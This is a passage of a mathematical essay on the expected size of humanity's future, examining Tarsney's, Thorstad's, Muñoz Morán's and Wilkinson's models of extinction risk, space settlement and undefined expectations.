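Halving the extinction risk doubles the expected total for a steady population but multiplies it by sixteen under cubic growth, because the population lasts twice as long on average and becomes eight times as large when it has twice as long to grow. Under cubic growth, cutting the risk to a tenth multiplies the expected total by 10,000.

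Most of the expected total comes from times that humanity is unlikely to reach. With a yearly extinction risk of r, the contribution per year peaks after 3/r years, when the population's growth rate has fallen to r. If the risk is 0.1%, the peak comes after 3,000 years, and humanity has a 5% chance of surviving that long. About 65% of the total comes from after the peak.

Actual settlement would not follow a smooth cubic curve, because stars cluster in galaxies with large gaps between them, and the expansion of the universe will eventually carry the remaining matter out of reach. But the expected total is still finite as long as the population stays below some cubic curve and the risk does not fall toward zero.

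### Tarsney's threshold

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses cubic growth to compare two ways of spending $1 million. He estimates that spending it on public health in poor countries would provide 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in good health. The alternative is to spend it on preventing extinction, for example through research on pandemics. He assumes that this research raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by a small amount p, and that settlement of other stars begins after that.

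The expected benefit of the research is

p × ∫ (E + w × m(st)) e^(−rt) dt

where t counts years from the start of settlement, E is the yearly value of life on Earth, w is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and m(st) is the number of stars within a distance st of Earth. Tarsney chooses mostly cautious values.

| Input | Value | Tarsney's basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of survival, p | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | All human labour for 1,000 years could add one percentage point, and $1 million buys a tiny share of that labour |
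| Value on Earth, E | 6 billion QALYs a year | Roughly the present level |
| Value per star, w | 300 million QALYs a year | Many stars have no planet like Earth |
| Speed, s | 0.1 times the speed of light | Studies of interstellar probes |
| Density of stars, d | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per cubic light-year | 200 billion stars within 130,000 light-years |

Tarsney's r includes both extinction risk and the chance that another civilisation would have taken humanity's place. He counts the second because, after such a replacement, it would make no difference whether the research had succeeded. He puts its yearly chance at one in a million or less, so at the threshold he finds, r is almost entirely extinction risk. He treats r as constant, though settlement might reduce it. Distance from Earth protects people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but he considers these minor compared with engineered pathogens,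 nuclear war and artificial superintelligence, against which distance may offer little protection.

As long as the settlers are still within the galaxy, the integral gives a benefit of

p × (E/r + 8πwds³/r⁴).

With the values in the table, this equals 10,000 QALYs when r is about 0.000135 a year, or 1.34% per century, which agrees with the threshold in Tarsney's paper. The research has a higher expected value than public health only if the risk is below this threshold. Life on Earth accounts for less than one of the 10,000 QALYs.

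Tarsney's figure for the density of stars beyond the galaxy appears to be ten times too high, since he uses 2 × 10¹⁵ stars for a region that he says contains 200 trillion (2 × 10¹⁴). This does not change the threshold, because at a risk of 0.000135, 99% of the value comes from the first 75,000 years, when the settlers have covered less than 7,500 light-years.

The threshold measures cost-effectiveness. It is the risk at which the future after the first thousand years has an expected value of 5 × 10¹⁷ QALYs, so that adding 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to the chance of having that future is worth 10,000 QALYs. The expected value is finite both above and below the threshold. Tarsney ends his calculation when the last stars burn out, in about 10¹⁴ years, but notes that any constant risk would keep the result finite even without an end date.

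The threshold also depends on p, the amount of safety $1 million can buy, which doesn't affect whether the future is finite. One estimate that Tarsney cites implies that p could be one in ten million. The threshold would then be about 6% a year, and the research would be justified even if nobody ever left Earth. With Tarsney's own p and no settlement, the threshold would be about 0.0000012% a year.

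If settlement goes ahead, errors in the other inputs have a limited effect on the threshold. The benefit depends on the fourth power of r, so sixteen times as many people around each star would only double the threshold. This makes it easier to accept the figure of 300 million QALYs per star, which Tarsney admits is largely arbitrary.

### Thorstad's slower settlers

Tarsney's settlers move on from each star without stopping. Thorstad thinks that people who reach an empty planet would have little reason to leave until it became crowded, and he allows a thousand years for that. If stars are about five light-years apart, the frontier advances at 0.005 times the speed of light, a twentieth of Tarsney's speed. While settlement is still within the galaxy, Thorstad's settlers have therefore reached only 1/8,000 as many stars as Tarsney's by any given date. Leaving Tarsney's other inputs unchanged,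 Thorstad finds that the research is the better option only if the yearly risk is below 0.0000145, or 0.145% per century.

Tarsney's formula gives almost the same answer, 0.0000143. The threshold is about 9.5 times lower than before, a much smaller drop than in the number of stars, again because of the fourth power. In describing the model, Thorstad mistakenly gives the value of Earth and of each star per century instead of per year, and a footnote swaps the densities inside and outside the galaxy, but neither error seems to have affected his threshold. He also writes that at a risk of 0.000135, public health would now be five hundred times as valuable as the research, but the formula gives about 4,700 times.

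| Yearly risk | 0.1 times the speed of light (Tarsney) | 0.005 times the speed of light (Thorstad) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001% | 33,000 | 4.1 |
| 0.0001% | 47 million | 41,000 |

*Expected value of the research as a multiple of the value of public health. The last column applies Tarsney's formula at Thorstad's speed.*

Thorstad leaves out travel time, but this makes little difference. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) calculates the speed of a settlement frontier by dividing the distance of each journey by the sum of the travel time and the pause before the next launch. A journey of five light-years at a tenth of the speed of light takes 50 years, so with a pause of about 1,000 years, the frontier moves at 0.0048 times the speed of light. Ships travelling at the speed of light would raise this only to just under 0.005, because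 the pauses are so much longer than the journeys.

A thousand years is a plausible time for filling a planet, since a group of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year would reach 300 million in about 1,270 years. It is less plausible that nobody would leave before then. If a few people travelled on immediately for reasons other than crowding, the frontier would still advance at Tarsney's assumed speed, but each star would reach its full population a thousand years later than in his model. That delay would lower his threshold only from 0.000135 to about 0.000131. The much larger drop that Thorstad finds therefore depends on his view that crowding is the main reason to migrate.

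Thorstad's slower speed also weakens an argument that Tarsney makes from uncertainty. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a one-in-a-thousand chance to space settlement, or to r being one in a million or less if settlement happens. Together these give a one-in-a-million chance that the research is worth at least 47 million times as much as public health, so its expected value is at least 47 times that of public health. At Thorstad's speed, the same chance adds only about 0.04 times the value of public health. The research could still be worth more than public health if it was more effective than Tarsney assumes, or if there was a small chance that each star could support vastly more people. Tarsney is uneasy about relying on probabilities this small.

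## Extinction risk that falls over time or is unknown

A population that grows with the cube of time has a finite expected total at any constant extinction risk above zero. If the risk instead falls toward zero quickly enough, even a population that never grows has an infinite expected total. The expected total can also be infinite if the risk is constant but nobody knows how low it is.

### A minimum level of risk

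In a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán concludes that the expected value of the future is finite if extinction risk does not fall to zero. The proof compares each year's contribution with the previous year's. If year t has value v_t when humanity survives, the ratio between the contributions of years t + 1 and t is

(1 − r_(t+1)) × v_(t+1)/v_t

and the sum is finite if this ratio settles at a number below 1. If the yearly risk settles at some level above zero, it is enough for v_(t+1)/v_t to settle at 1 or less. This covers value that stays constant and value that grows linearly, quadratically, cubically or with any other fixed power of time, because the yearly percentage growth of all these paths shrinks to zero. It also covers logistic growth, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

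Muñoz Morán notes that the proof fails if risk decays exponentially to zero or if value grows exponentially without a cap. In the second case, the threshold from the constant-rate model applies again, so the sum is finite only if the long-run risk is above n/(1 + n).

The conclusion is slightly broader than the proof, because risk can keep returning without settling at a positive level. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction in years 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and no risk in any other year. The chance of surviving past year t is then between 1/(2t) and 1/t, so the expected total is infinite even for a steady population. If the yearly risk never drops below some positive minimum, the expected total is finite for a population that grows with any fixed power of time.

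The minimum risk also largely determines the size of the finite sum. In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, the yearly risk is 0.2229% for a century, giving a 20% chance of extinction, and 0.01% every year after that, a figure chosen "for no particular reason". Over 10,000 years, the expected total for a steady population is equivalent to about 5,117 years at its present size. With no end date, the total would be about 8,090 years, of which 90 come from the first century. If the later risk were a hundred times lower, the total would be about 800,000 years.

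### How fast the risk falls

The sum can be finite even if the risk falls toward zero. Suppose the risk in year t is c/t, where c is a constant, so the risk halves whenever t doubles. (Years are counted from far enough back that c/t is below 1 today.) For small risks, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the logarithm of the survival probability falls by about c/t in year t. These decreases add up to about c × ln t plus a constant, so the survival probability falls in proportion to t^(−c). If the population grows in proportion to t^k, year t contributes an amount proportional to t^(k−c). The sum of these contributions is finite only if k − c is below −1, so c must exceed k + 1.

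Grouping the years into periods that each last twice as long as the one before gives the same answer. Under cubic growth, each period has eight times the population of the previous one, so it has sixteen times as many person-years. The sum is finite only if humanity has less than a one-in-sixteen chance of surviving from each period to the next. With a risk of c/t, that chance is 2^(−c).

| Population growth | Value of c needed | Chance of surviving each doubling of time |
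|---|---|---|
| None | above 1 | below 1/2 |
| Linear | above 2 | below 1/4 |
| Quadratic | above 3 | below 1/8 |
| Cubic | above 4 | below 1/16 |

*Conditions for a finite expected total when the yearly risk is c/t.*

We can learn little from the present risk about which condition holds. Suppose a steady population faces an extinction risk of 0.1% this year. If the risk stays there, the expected total is 1,000 years' worth of the present population. If the risk t years from now is 2/(2,000 + t), the total is 2,000 years' worth. If it is 1/(1,000 + t), the total is infinite, but it accumulates very slowly, reaching about 6,900 years' worth after a million years and 13,800 after a billion. After a century, the risks in these three futures would be 0.1%, 0.095% and 0.091%, and no one could tell them apart by observation.

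If the risk falls more slowly than c/t, for example in proportion to 1/√t, the expected total is finite even if the population grows as any fixed power of time. If the risk falls much faster, for example by a constant percentage each year, the yearly risks add up to a finite number, and humanity has a positive chance of never dying out. A risk that starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% a year adds up to 10%, which leaves about a 90% chance of surviving forever. The expected population in every future year is then at least 90% of the present population, so the total is infinite even without growth.

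Other species provide some evidence about how extinction risk changes with age. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) compares constant risk with a power law, under which risk falls as a species gets older. Constant risk fits the fossil record of the artiodactyls, the hoofed mammals that include deer, pigs and cattle. Humans may differ, because no other species has been able to study the dangers it faces and act on them.

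Some researchers expect technology to follow Lindy's law, which holds that a thing's expected remaining life is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies this to signals from other civilisations and shows that it leads to a power law. If expected remaining life is a times age, then c = 1 + 1/a. If a civilisation can always expect to last as long again as it already has, then c = 2, and the total is finite for a steady population but infinite for one that grows linearly. Under cubic growth, the total is finite only if expected remaining life is less than a third of age. We can't use Lindy's law to determine whether a steady population has a finite total, because the law assumes that expected remaining life is finite.

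### A dangerous period followed by safety

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that many civilisations might invent the means to destroy themselves before learning to control them, and he called this stage the time of perils. According to the time of perils hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level for good if humanity survives. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad models this as m centuries with a risk of r per century, followed by a lower risk, r′, in every later century. If each century has value v, the expected value of the future is

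[1 − (1 − r)^m] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^m × v(1 − r′)/r′.

With two centuries at 20% and a later risk of 0.1%, the future is worth about 641 centuries of human life, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%. Almost all of this comes after the dangerous period. It also makes reducing risk now much more valuable:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
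| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

*Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.*

Thorstad concludes that preventing extinction has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20% per century for twenty centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of reaching safety, so preventing extinction this century would probably just leave humanity to face the next century's risk. The results are less discouraging if the present risk is lower. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, considers a risk of 10% per century that drops to 0.1% after a thousand years. In that case humanity can expect about 350 more centuries, and halving this century's risk adds about 20. If the risk stayed at 10%, halving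 it this century would add only half a century.

Without growth, the expected total is finite for every constant r′ above zero, however small, and infinite if r′ is zero or falls so fast that all later risks add up to a finite number. In the infinite case, the length of the dangerous period no longer matters, because even a 1% chance of an endless steady population makes the expectation infinite.

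Growth makes a future with low but constant risk much larger. Muñoz Morán considers cutting the extinction risk of the next five years by one part in ten thousand during a time of perils. The reduction is worth about three days of the present world's value if yearly value stays constant, and about 55,000 years if it grows cubically. Adding a second dangerous era later reduces both figures by just under a fifth.

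### A constant risk of unknown size

Even if the risk really is constant, we have to average over the levels it might have. Suppose that every level of risk per period between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of surviving t periods is then the average of (1 − r)^t over all these levels,

∫ (1 − r)^t dr = 1/(t + 1)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Humanity's expected number of further periods is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. For every particular risk above zero, the expected number is (1 − r)/r, which is finite, and a risk of exactly zero has probability zero. The average is infinite because (1 − r)/r rises so steeply near zero.

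After humanity has survived t periods, its estimated chance of dying out in the next one is 1/(t + 2), which is the borderline case of c/t with c = 1. The estimate falls even though the actual risk is constant, because survival is evidence that the risk was low from the start. This affects the expected total population in the same way as a real fall in risk.

If every level of extinction risk per period is equally likely, down to a minimum of one in a million, the expected duration is about 13 periods. It rises to 27 with a minimum of one in a trillion. These durations are short because the assumption leaves only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the risk is below 0.1%. Someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude might instead treat a risk between 0.1% and 1% as just as likely as one between 1% and 10%, and so on down to the minimum. The expected duration is then about 72,000 periods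 with a minimum of one in a million, and about 36 billion with a minimum of one in a trillion.

Population growth makes the result even more sensitive to very low risks. If the population grows as the cube of time, the expected total for a known risk r is proportional to 1/r⁴. The average over possible values of r is then finite only if the probability density shrinks faster than r³ near zero, which means that halving r must cut the density to less than an eighth.

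When the extinction risk is unknown, a small chance that it is very low can account for almost all of the expected future population. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the yearly risk is one in a thousand and a 1% chance that it is one in ten billion. If the population stays steady, the higher risk contributes 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 years' worth of the present population to the expected total, and the lower risk contributes 0.01 × 10 billion = 100 million years' worth, or 99.999% of the total. Averaging the two risks first would give a yearly risk of about 0.099% and a total of only 1,010 years' worth, which is too low by a factor of about 100,000.

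The longer humanity survives, the more probable the low-risk hypothesis becomes. After about 4,600 years of survival, the two levels would be equally likely, and after 10,000 years the lower one would have a probability above 99%. The same pattern appears in *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015), which uses a mixture of two constant mortality rates to predict how long search queries stay popular. The mixture's overall mortality rate falls over time because queries with the higher rate tend to disappear first.

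### Weitzman's argument for the lowest rate

Economists know this effect from an argument about discount rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argues that because nobody knows what return capital will earn in the distant future, we should value a distant benefit by averaging the discount factors that the possible rates imply, rather than the rates themselves. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average factor is equivalent to a single rate of 2.8% over ten years, 1.7% over a hundred and 1.07% over a thousand. A 5% rate makes distant benefits nearly worthless, so almost all of their average value comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%.

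Weitzman's argument has influenced policy. Freeman, Groom and Pizer say that the British and French governments already use discount rates that decline over time, and they discuss a method for deriving such rates that comes from Weitzman's work.

Extinction risk discounts the future in the same way as an interest rate, so uncertainty about either has the same effect. The further ahead we look, the closer the effective extinction risk gets to the lowest level we consider possible. If that level is above zero, the expected size of the future population is finite for a steady population, though perhaps enormous. If the possible levels extend down to zero, it may be infinite. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* similarly finds that expected climate damage approaches infinity if the rate at which we discount future welfare is uncertain and has even an infinitesimal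 probability of lying close to zero.

The argument works only if the uncertainty is about a level of risk that persists. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) shows that uncertain interest rates justify lower discounting of the distant future when they are persistent, so that a low rate now makes a low rate later more likely. The same applies to extinction risk. If the risk were drawn afresh each year, with a 99% chance of one in a thousand and a 1% chance of one in ten billion, a run of low-risk years would soon end. It would then be right to use the average risk of 0.099%, which gives a total of 1,010.

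### Whether risk has a lowest level

One objection to the minimum of 0.01% a year in Muñoz Morán's example is that it makes a long future absurdly unlikely. At that risk, the chance of lasting another million years is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The chance would be no better for a civilisation that had already lasted two million years since its dangerous period, though one might expect such a civilisation to have a decent chance of lasting a third million. Muñoz Morán replies that 0.01% a year still gives a 99% chance of surviving each century and that risk could rise as well as fall, but grants that risk is unlikely to stay constant over long eras and that a much lower minimum may be more realistic.

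Assuming a lower minimum risk meets the objection about surviving a million years and still keeps the expected total finite. At a risk of one in a million per century, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving that long. If the population stayed at its present size, its expected future total would be that size multiplied by 100 million years. Whether we can be certain of any minimum is a harder question, because the expected total can become infinite again if the possible values of the risk extend down to zero.

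The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2013 that it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years. If the risk of extinction is constant, a 1% chance requires a yearly risk below about five in a billion. Sittler answers that a very low probability no longer seems overconfident when we consider that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row. Even if the risk were one in a million per century, the chance of surviving them all would be only about 1 in 22,000.

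Sittler thinks that whether extinction risk falls or stays constant depends on what causes it. If most of the risk comes from a few sources, such as wars between major powers and pandemics, then a humanity that survived another thousand centuries would almost certainly have brought them under control and would face little risk afterwards. Constant risk is more plausible under Bostrom's analogy, in which inventing a technology is like drawing a ball from an urn and a black ball ends civilisation. If the urn never runs out, each new draw carries some risk, however well people have learned to handle earlier inventions.

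Humanity might eventually run out of new technologies to develop, though. Ord describes a state of technological maturity, in which humanity has developed every major feasible technology and survived them all. Sittler points out that reaching it could be very dangerous. If it takes 500 technologies that each carry an independent 1% risk of extinction, the chance of reaching maturity is only about 0.7%. The expected future population would then be less than a hundredth as large as it would be if maturity were certain, but it would still be infinite if maturity brought permanent safety.

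Physics might impose a minimum extinction risk that no technology could remove. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, mentions the danger that the vacuum of space might collapse, with one estimate as low as 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰ a year. If that risk applied everywhere and forever, the expected total would be finite even if the population grew as any fixed power of time. For a steady population, it would still equal 10⁶⁰⁰ years at the present size. But if there is any chance that the vacuum is stable and that humanity can eliminate every other danger, the expected total is infinite unless something else, such as a lack of usable energy, ends the future.

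### What past survival shows

Natural dangers alone almost certainly could not produce a minimum extinction risk of 0.01% a year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. With a constant yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 (about 0.007%), humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so a higher natural risk is almost impossible. With a risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too.

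Using the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* instead makes both bounds ten times lower, at 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 870,000. The method doesn't need a list of dangers, so it covers unknown natural causes as well as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the results consistent with how long other mammals and early human species lasted.

Survivorship bias is a possible problem, because only a species that has survived can study its own past. Humanity would see a long record of survival even if it had just been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this with several models of how early humans became capable of science. If this required a single chance event with a constant yearly probability, correcting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, however rare the event was. In a very dangerous world, the few species that became capable of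 science would have done so quickly, so they would see a short past. The bias is severe only if becoming capable of science takes an almost fixed time close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

These results set an upper limit on natural risk. The true risk could be almost zero, so they do not establish the minimum risk that would keep the expected total finite. They also assume that present risk is no higher than the past average, which is reasonable for asteroids but not for dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear or biological warfare. The record for those dangers is too short to be reassuring, because the same method applied to the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons would rule out only yearly risks above about 16% by the stricter standard and 3% by the looser one.

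Newberry argues that human action is nevertheless more likely to lengthen humanity's expected lifespan than to shorten it. He uses Ord's estimate that humanity would last about a million years if it faced only natural risks. Human-made dangers can remove at most that million years, whereas learning to control risk could add hundreds of millions. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a billion years would add a million years to the expected lifespan. The expected future could therefore be long even if risk is high this century, provided there is a reasonable chance of lasting safety, which Thorstad doubts.

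### Whether human-made risk will fall

Ord estimates natural existential risk at about one in ten thousand per century and total existential risk this century at one in six. If he is right, nearly all of the present danger comes from human activity, and ending the time of perils means controlling what people do. He agrees with Sagan that humanity has become powerful faster than wise, but he thinks humanity is still young and expects it to develop virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. He also expects some progress on one danger to carry over to the next. Lessons from nuclear arms control may help with later weapons, and stable institutions could deal with new risks as they arise. If reducing extinction risk is clearly worthwhile, future generations may do it systematically.

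In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that this account lacks detail. People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies. Future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning gives grounds to expect risk to rise. They therefore need to explain why humanity will soon become much better at managing it. Unity, for instance, would make governments care about people outside their borders. This would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as important to India or China, which each have over 15%. Thorstad considers even a factor of twenty far too little to produce the fall in risk that the hypothesis requires. The comparison is only suggestive, because making extinction prevention twenty times as important to a government could reduce the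 risk by more or less than a factor of twenty.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, extinction risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of goods and services that improve safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose from extinction, so it makes sense to move workers and researchers into safety. Risk may rise at first, but if ε is not much larger than β and society allocates its resources optimally, it eventually falls exponentially toward zero. The remaining risks would then add up to a finite number, so the expected number of future people would be infinite even if the population stayed steady.

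Thorstad doubts that consumption is the main cause of extinction risk. Burning fossil fuels does increase climate risk, but engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, the dangers that most worry people like Ord, come from advances in technology. Research on safety can also create new dangers. Technology that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one toward Earth, and Ord himself advises against developing it. We also can't assume that societies will allocate resources optimally. Each country would prefer others to pay for protecting the world, and governments that face frequent elections have little reason to spend money on the distant future.

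These objections make a rapid fall in risk seem less likely, which matters for Thorstad's argument about the value of preventing extinction today. They matter less for whether the expected total is finite, because a fall that comes after thousands of years, or that has only a small chance of happening, still makes the expectation infinite if the remaining risks then add up to a finite sum. Thorstad also leaves open whether AI could end the time of perils.

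Space settlement might also lower the risk. Like Tarsney, Thorstad doubts that it would offer much protection against engineered pandemics or a hostile superintelligence, at least in its early stages. A pathogen that could kill everyone on Earth might also reach Mars. He allows that people spread over many light-years could have years to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, though spreading that far would take many millennia.

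## Isolated settlements that multiply

If people spread far enough through space, no single disaster could reach them all. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and in the standard cosmological model distant galaxies will eventually move apart so fast that nothing can travel between them, even at the speed of light. Humanity would then die out only if every isolated settlement failed separately. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson models such a future and argues that its expected value is undefined.

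The model starts from a date beyond which present evidence supports no specific predictions, perhaps 1,000 or a billion years from now. Wilkinson thinks it would be wildly overconfident to give humanity no chance of surviving until then. After that date, each settlement has a constant chance per year of founding another and a constant chance of dying out, whatever happens to the rest. Each settlement stays the same size, so the size of the future is proportional to the number of settlement-years, the sum of all the settlements' lifetimes.

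### Founding and failure

Let b be the rate at which each settlement founds new ones and d the rate at which each fails. Starting from one settlement, the expected number after t years is e^((b − d)t), and the expected total of settlement-years is

∫ e^((b − d)t) dt = 1/(d − b)

if d is greater than b. Otherwise it is infinite. Suppose settlements fail at a rate of 1% per century, so that each lasts 10,000 years on average.

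| Founding rate per century | Expected number of settlements, including the first | Expected settlement-years | Chance that any settlement remains after a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 4 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 0.9% | 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 0.99% | 100 | 1 million | 0.58% |
| 1% | infinite | infinite | 0.99% |

*For unequal rates, the last column follows from the extinction probability in *On a fractional linear birth–death process* (2011).*

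When the two rates are equal, the expected number of settlements stays at one forever. The chance that any remain after t years is 1/(1 + bt), and if any do, there are 1 + bt of them on average. The yearly risk of total extinction therefore falls roughly as 1/t while the surviving population grows linearly. Under the earlier conditions for a falling risk, this growth is too fast for the expected total to be finite.

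### How the total is distributed

Wilkinson assumes that settlements found new ones at a rate b that is at least as high as the rate d at which they fail. He says that his argument does not depend on infinite outcomes. If the rates are known, it works without infinite outcomes only when b and d are exactly equal.

One settlement existing for one year is one settlement-year. When there are 50 settlements, foundings and failures happen 50 times as often as when there is one, but 50 settlement-years also pass in each calendar year. So however many settlements exist, new ones are founded at rate b and existing ones fail at rate d per settlement-year. The total number of settlement-years before extinction is therefore the time, measured in settlement-years, that a random walk with these rates takes to first reach zero from one.

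Guiol, Machado and Schinazi (2011), in *On a link between a species survival time in an evolution model*, solve the same problem for a model in which species appear at random and the least fit die out first. In settlement terms, their formula for the probability density of a total v is

√(d/b) × e^(−(b + d)v) × I₁(2v√(bd)) / v

where I₁ is a modified Bessel function. Wilkinson gives the same formula, with an extra factor of one half because he divides the probability between good and bad futures. For large x, I₁(x) is close to e^x/√(2πx), so for large v the density is proportional to

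v^(−3/2) × e^(−v(√d − √b)²).

If d is greater than b, the exponential factor makes very large totals rare enough that the expectation is finite. With d at 1% per century and b at 0.99%, the factor starts to matter at around 400 million settlement-years. Guiol and colleagues state the mean as 2d/(d − b), but their generating function gives 1/(d − b), which agrees with the integral above.

If b equals d, the exponential factor disappears. With both at 1% per century, half of all histories produce fewer than about 11,000 settlement-years, but 5.6% produce over a million and 0.56% produce over a hundred million. The chance of exceeding a large total falls only tenfold when that total is a hundred times larger, so the expected total is infinite even though every history ends.

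If b is greater than d, the chance that the settlements never die out is 1 − d/b. With b at 1.1% and d at 1%, that chance is about 9%. The histories in which settlements survive forever contain infinitely many settlement-years, and they alone make the expectation infinite. The other 91% of histories average 100,000 settlement-years each, and very large totals are as rare among them as they would be if b were 1% and d were 1.1%.

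This undermines Wilkinson's claim that an analogous problem would remain for a decision theory that ignored infinite outcomes and compared only finite ones. If b is known to be greater than d, no such problem would remain, because the finite histories have a finite expectation. The simplified distribution he uses in place of the exact one gives infinite totals a probability of zero, but it matches the model only when b equals d.

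### Uncertain rates

The founding and failure of settlements have different causes, so their rates are very unlikely to be exactly equal. But nobody knows what the rates will be, and this uncertainty, which Wilkinson does not consider, restores his result.

Suppose that settlements fail at a rate d of 1% per century, and that the rate b at which each settlement founds new ones is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1%. The probability that the two rates are exactly equal is zero, and the settlements always die out eventually. But the expected total is the average of 1/(d − b) over the possible values of b, which is infinite, just as it was for a steady population with a constant extinction risk of unknown size.

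The expected total is infinite only because b might be extremely close to d. If the founding rate could be at most 0.99%, the expected total would be about 47,000 settlement-years, and if it could be at most 0.9999%, about 92,000. If b might also exceed d, infinite histories become possible again, but the finite histories alone already have an infinite expectation.

The result requires the probability density of d − b to stay above zero as d − b approaches zero. Someone sure that d exceeded b by at least 0.01% per century would expect at most a million settlement-years. The expected total would also be finite if the density shrank to zero in proportion to d − b. It is hard to think of evidence about the distant future that would justify either belief, so Wilkinson's conclusion seems fairly secure within his model. Uncertainty about d − b makes very large totals somewhat rarer than he assumes,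 because the probability density of a total v then falls as v^(−2) instead of v^(−3/2).

### Catastrophes that strike every settlement

Some disaster might make life impossible everywhere at once. Suppose the yearly risk of this is a constant r. The expected number of settlements after t years is then e^((b − d − r)t), and the expected total is finite only if r exceeds b − d, when it equals 1/(d + r − b). With b at 1.1% and d at 1% per century, the number of settlements grows by about 0.001% a year, so the shared risk would have to be above one in 100,000 a year. If b and d are equal, any constant shared risk above zero is enough, even 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰.

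Wilkinson replies that such disasters may be physically impossible. Escaping one this year is correlated with escaping one next year, because both depend on what the laws of physics allow. We should give positive probability to laws under which nothing could strike every settlement at once. The expected future population averages over the possibilities with and without shared disasters, so if it is infinite without them, it is infinite overall.

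The reply is sound, but it only removes r. Even without shared disasters, the expected future population is infinite only if settlements are founded at least as fast as they fail, or if there is enough uncertainty about whether they are. Isolation also doesn't protect against dangers that settlers bring with them. If all settlements inherit the same unsafe technology, they may destroy themselves one by one for the same reason, which in the model raises d for all of them.

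A shared danger can even strengthen Wilkinson's case. If r is above zero but below b − d, the settlements are certain to die out eventually, so every history is finite. Yet the expected total is infinite, as it was for the doubling population, and the rates need not balance exactly for this to happen. The chance of a total above v falls roughly as v^(−r/(b − d)). When r is half of b − d, very large totals are about as likely as when b equals d.

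This version requires the settlements to multiply exponentially for as long as they last, which physics may not allow. Wilkinson answers that we do not know that endless exponential growth is impossible, and that his model does not need it. The second point is true when b equals d, because the number of surviving settlements then grows only in proportion to time. That number must still have no upper limit.

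### Futures that are worse than nothing

Wilkinson also allows for bad lives. He first supposes that the average settlement-year is equally likely to have a value of +1 or −1 on some scale, however many settlements there are. The expectation is then undefined rather than infinite, as it was when the doubling population was equally likely to be happy or miserable.

He compares this with three games, including the Pasadena game, whose prizes of 2, −2, 8/3, −4, … have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … respectively.

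The prize in the Agnesi game can be any number v, with probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)). Prizes between 0 and a large number M add about ln(M)/π to the expected value, and prizes between −M and 0 subtract the same amount, so counting prizes from −M to M gives zero. Counting them from −M to 2M gives about 0.22, however large M is. We could get any other number by changing the ratio between the two limits.

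Wilkinson's Aquila game, a simplified version of the settlement model, has a density of a/(k + |v|^(3/2)), where a and k are positive constants. Extreme prizes are more common in it than in the Agnesi game, and the expected value calculated over prizes from −M to 2M grows without limit as M increases. The settlement model produces extreme totals like those of the Aquila game when founding and failure rates are equal, and totals more like those of the Agnesi game when the rates are uncertain.

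The problem remains even if good futures are more likely than bad ones. Wilkinson expects future civilisations to aim for happiness more often than misery, and to have the technology to achieve it. But even a 1% chance that the average life is bad adds an infinite negative amount to the expected value. This depends on his assumption that miserable civilisations would multiply as readily as happy ones. If miserable civilisations always failed faster than they spread, by at least some minimum margin, bad futures would subtract only a finite amount and the expected value would be positive and infinite.

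Any prospect with a positive probability of the Aquila game also has an undefined expectation, so the expected value of the future is undefined if there is any chance that the settlement model is right. Wilkinson is less convinced by a similar, shorter argument that someone might one day play the Pasadena game with moral value as the prize, and that any chance of this would make the expected value of the future undefined. He allows that we may know that nobody ever will. It may also be rational to give every possible outcome some probability without doing the same for every possible game.

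### Comparing options with undefined expectations

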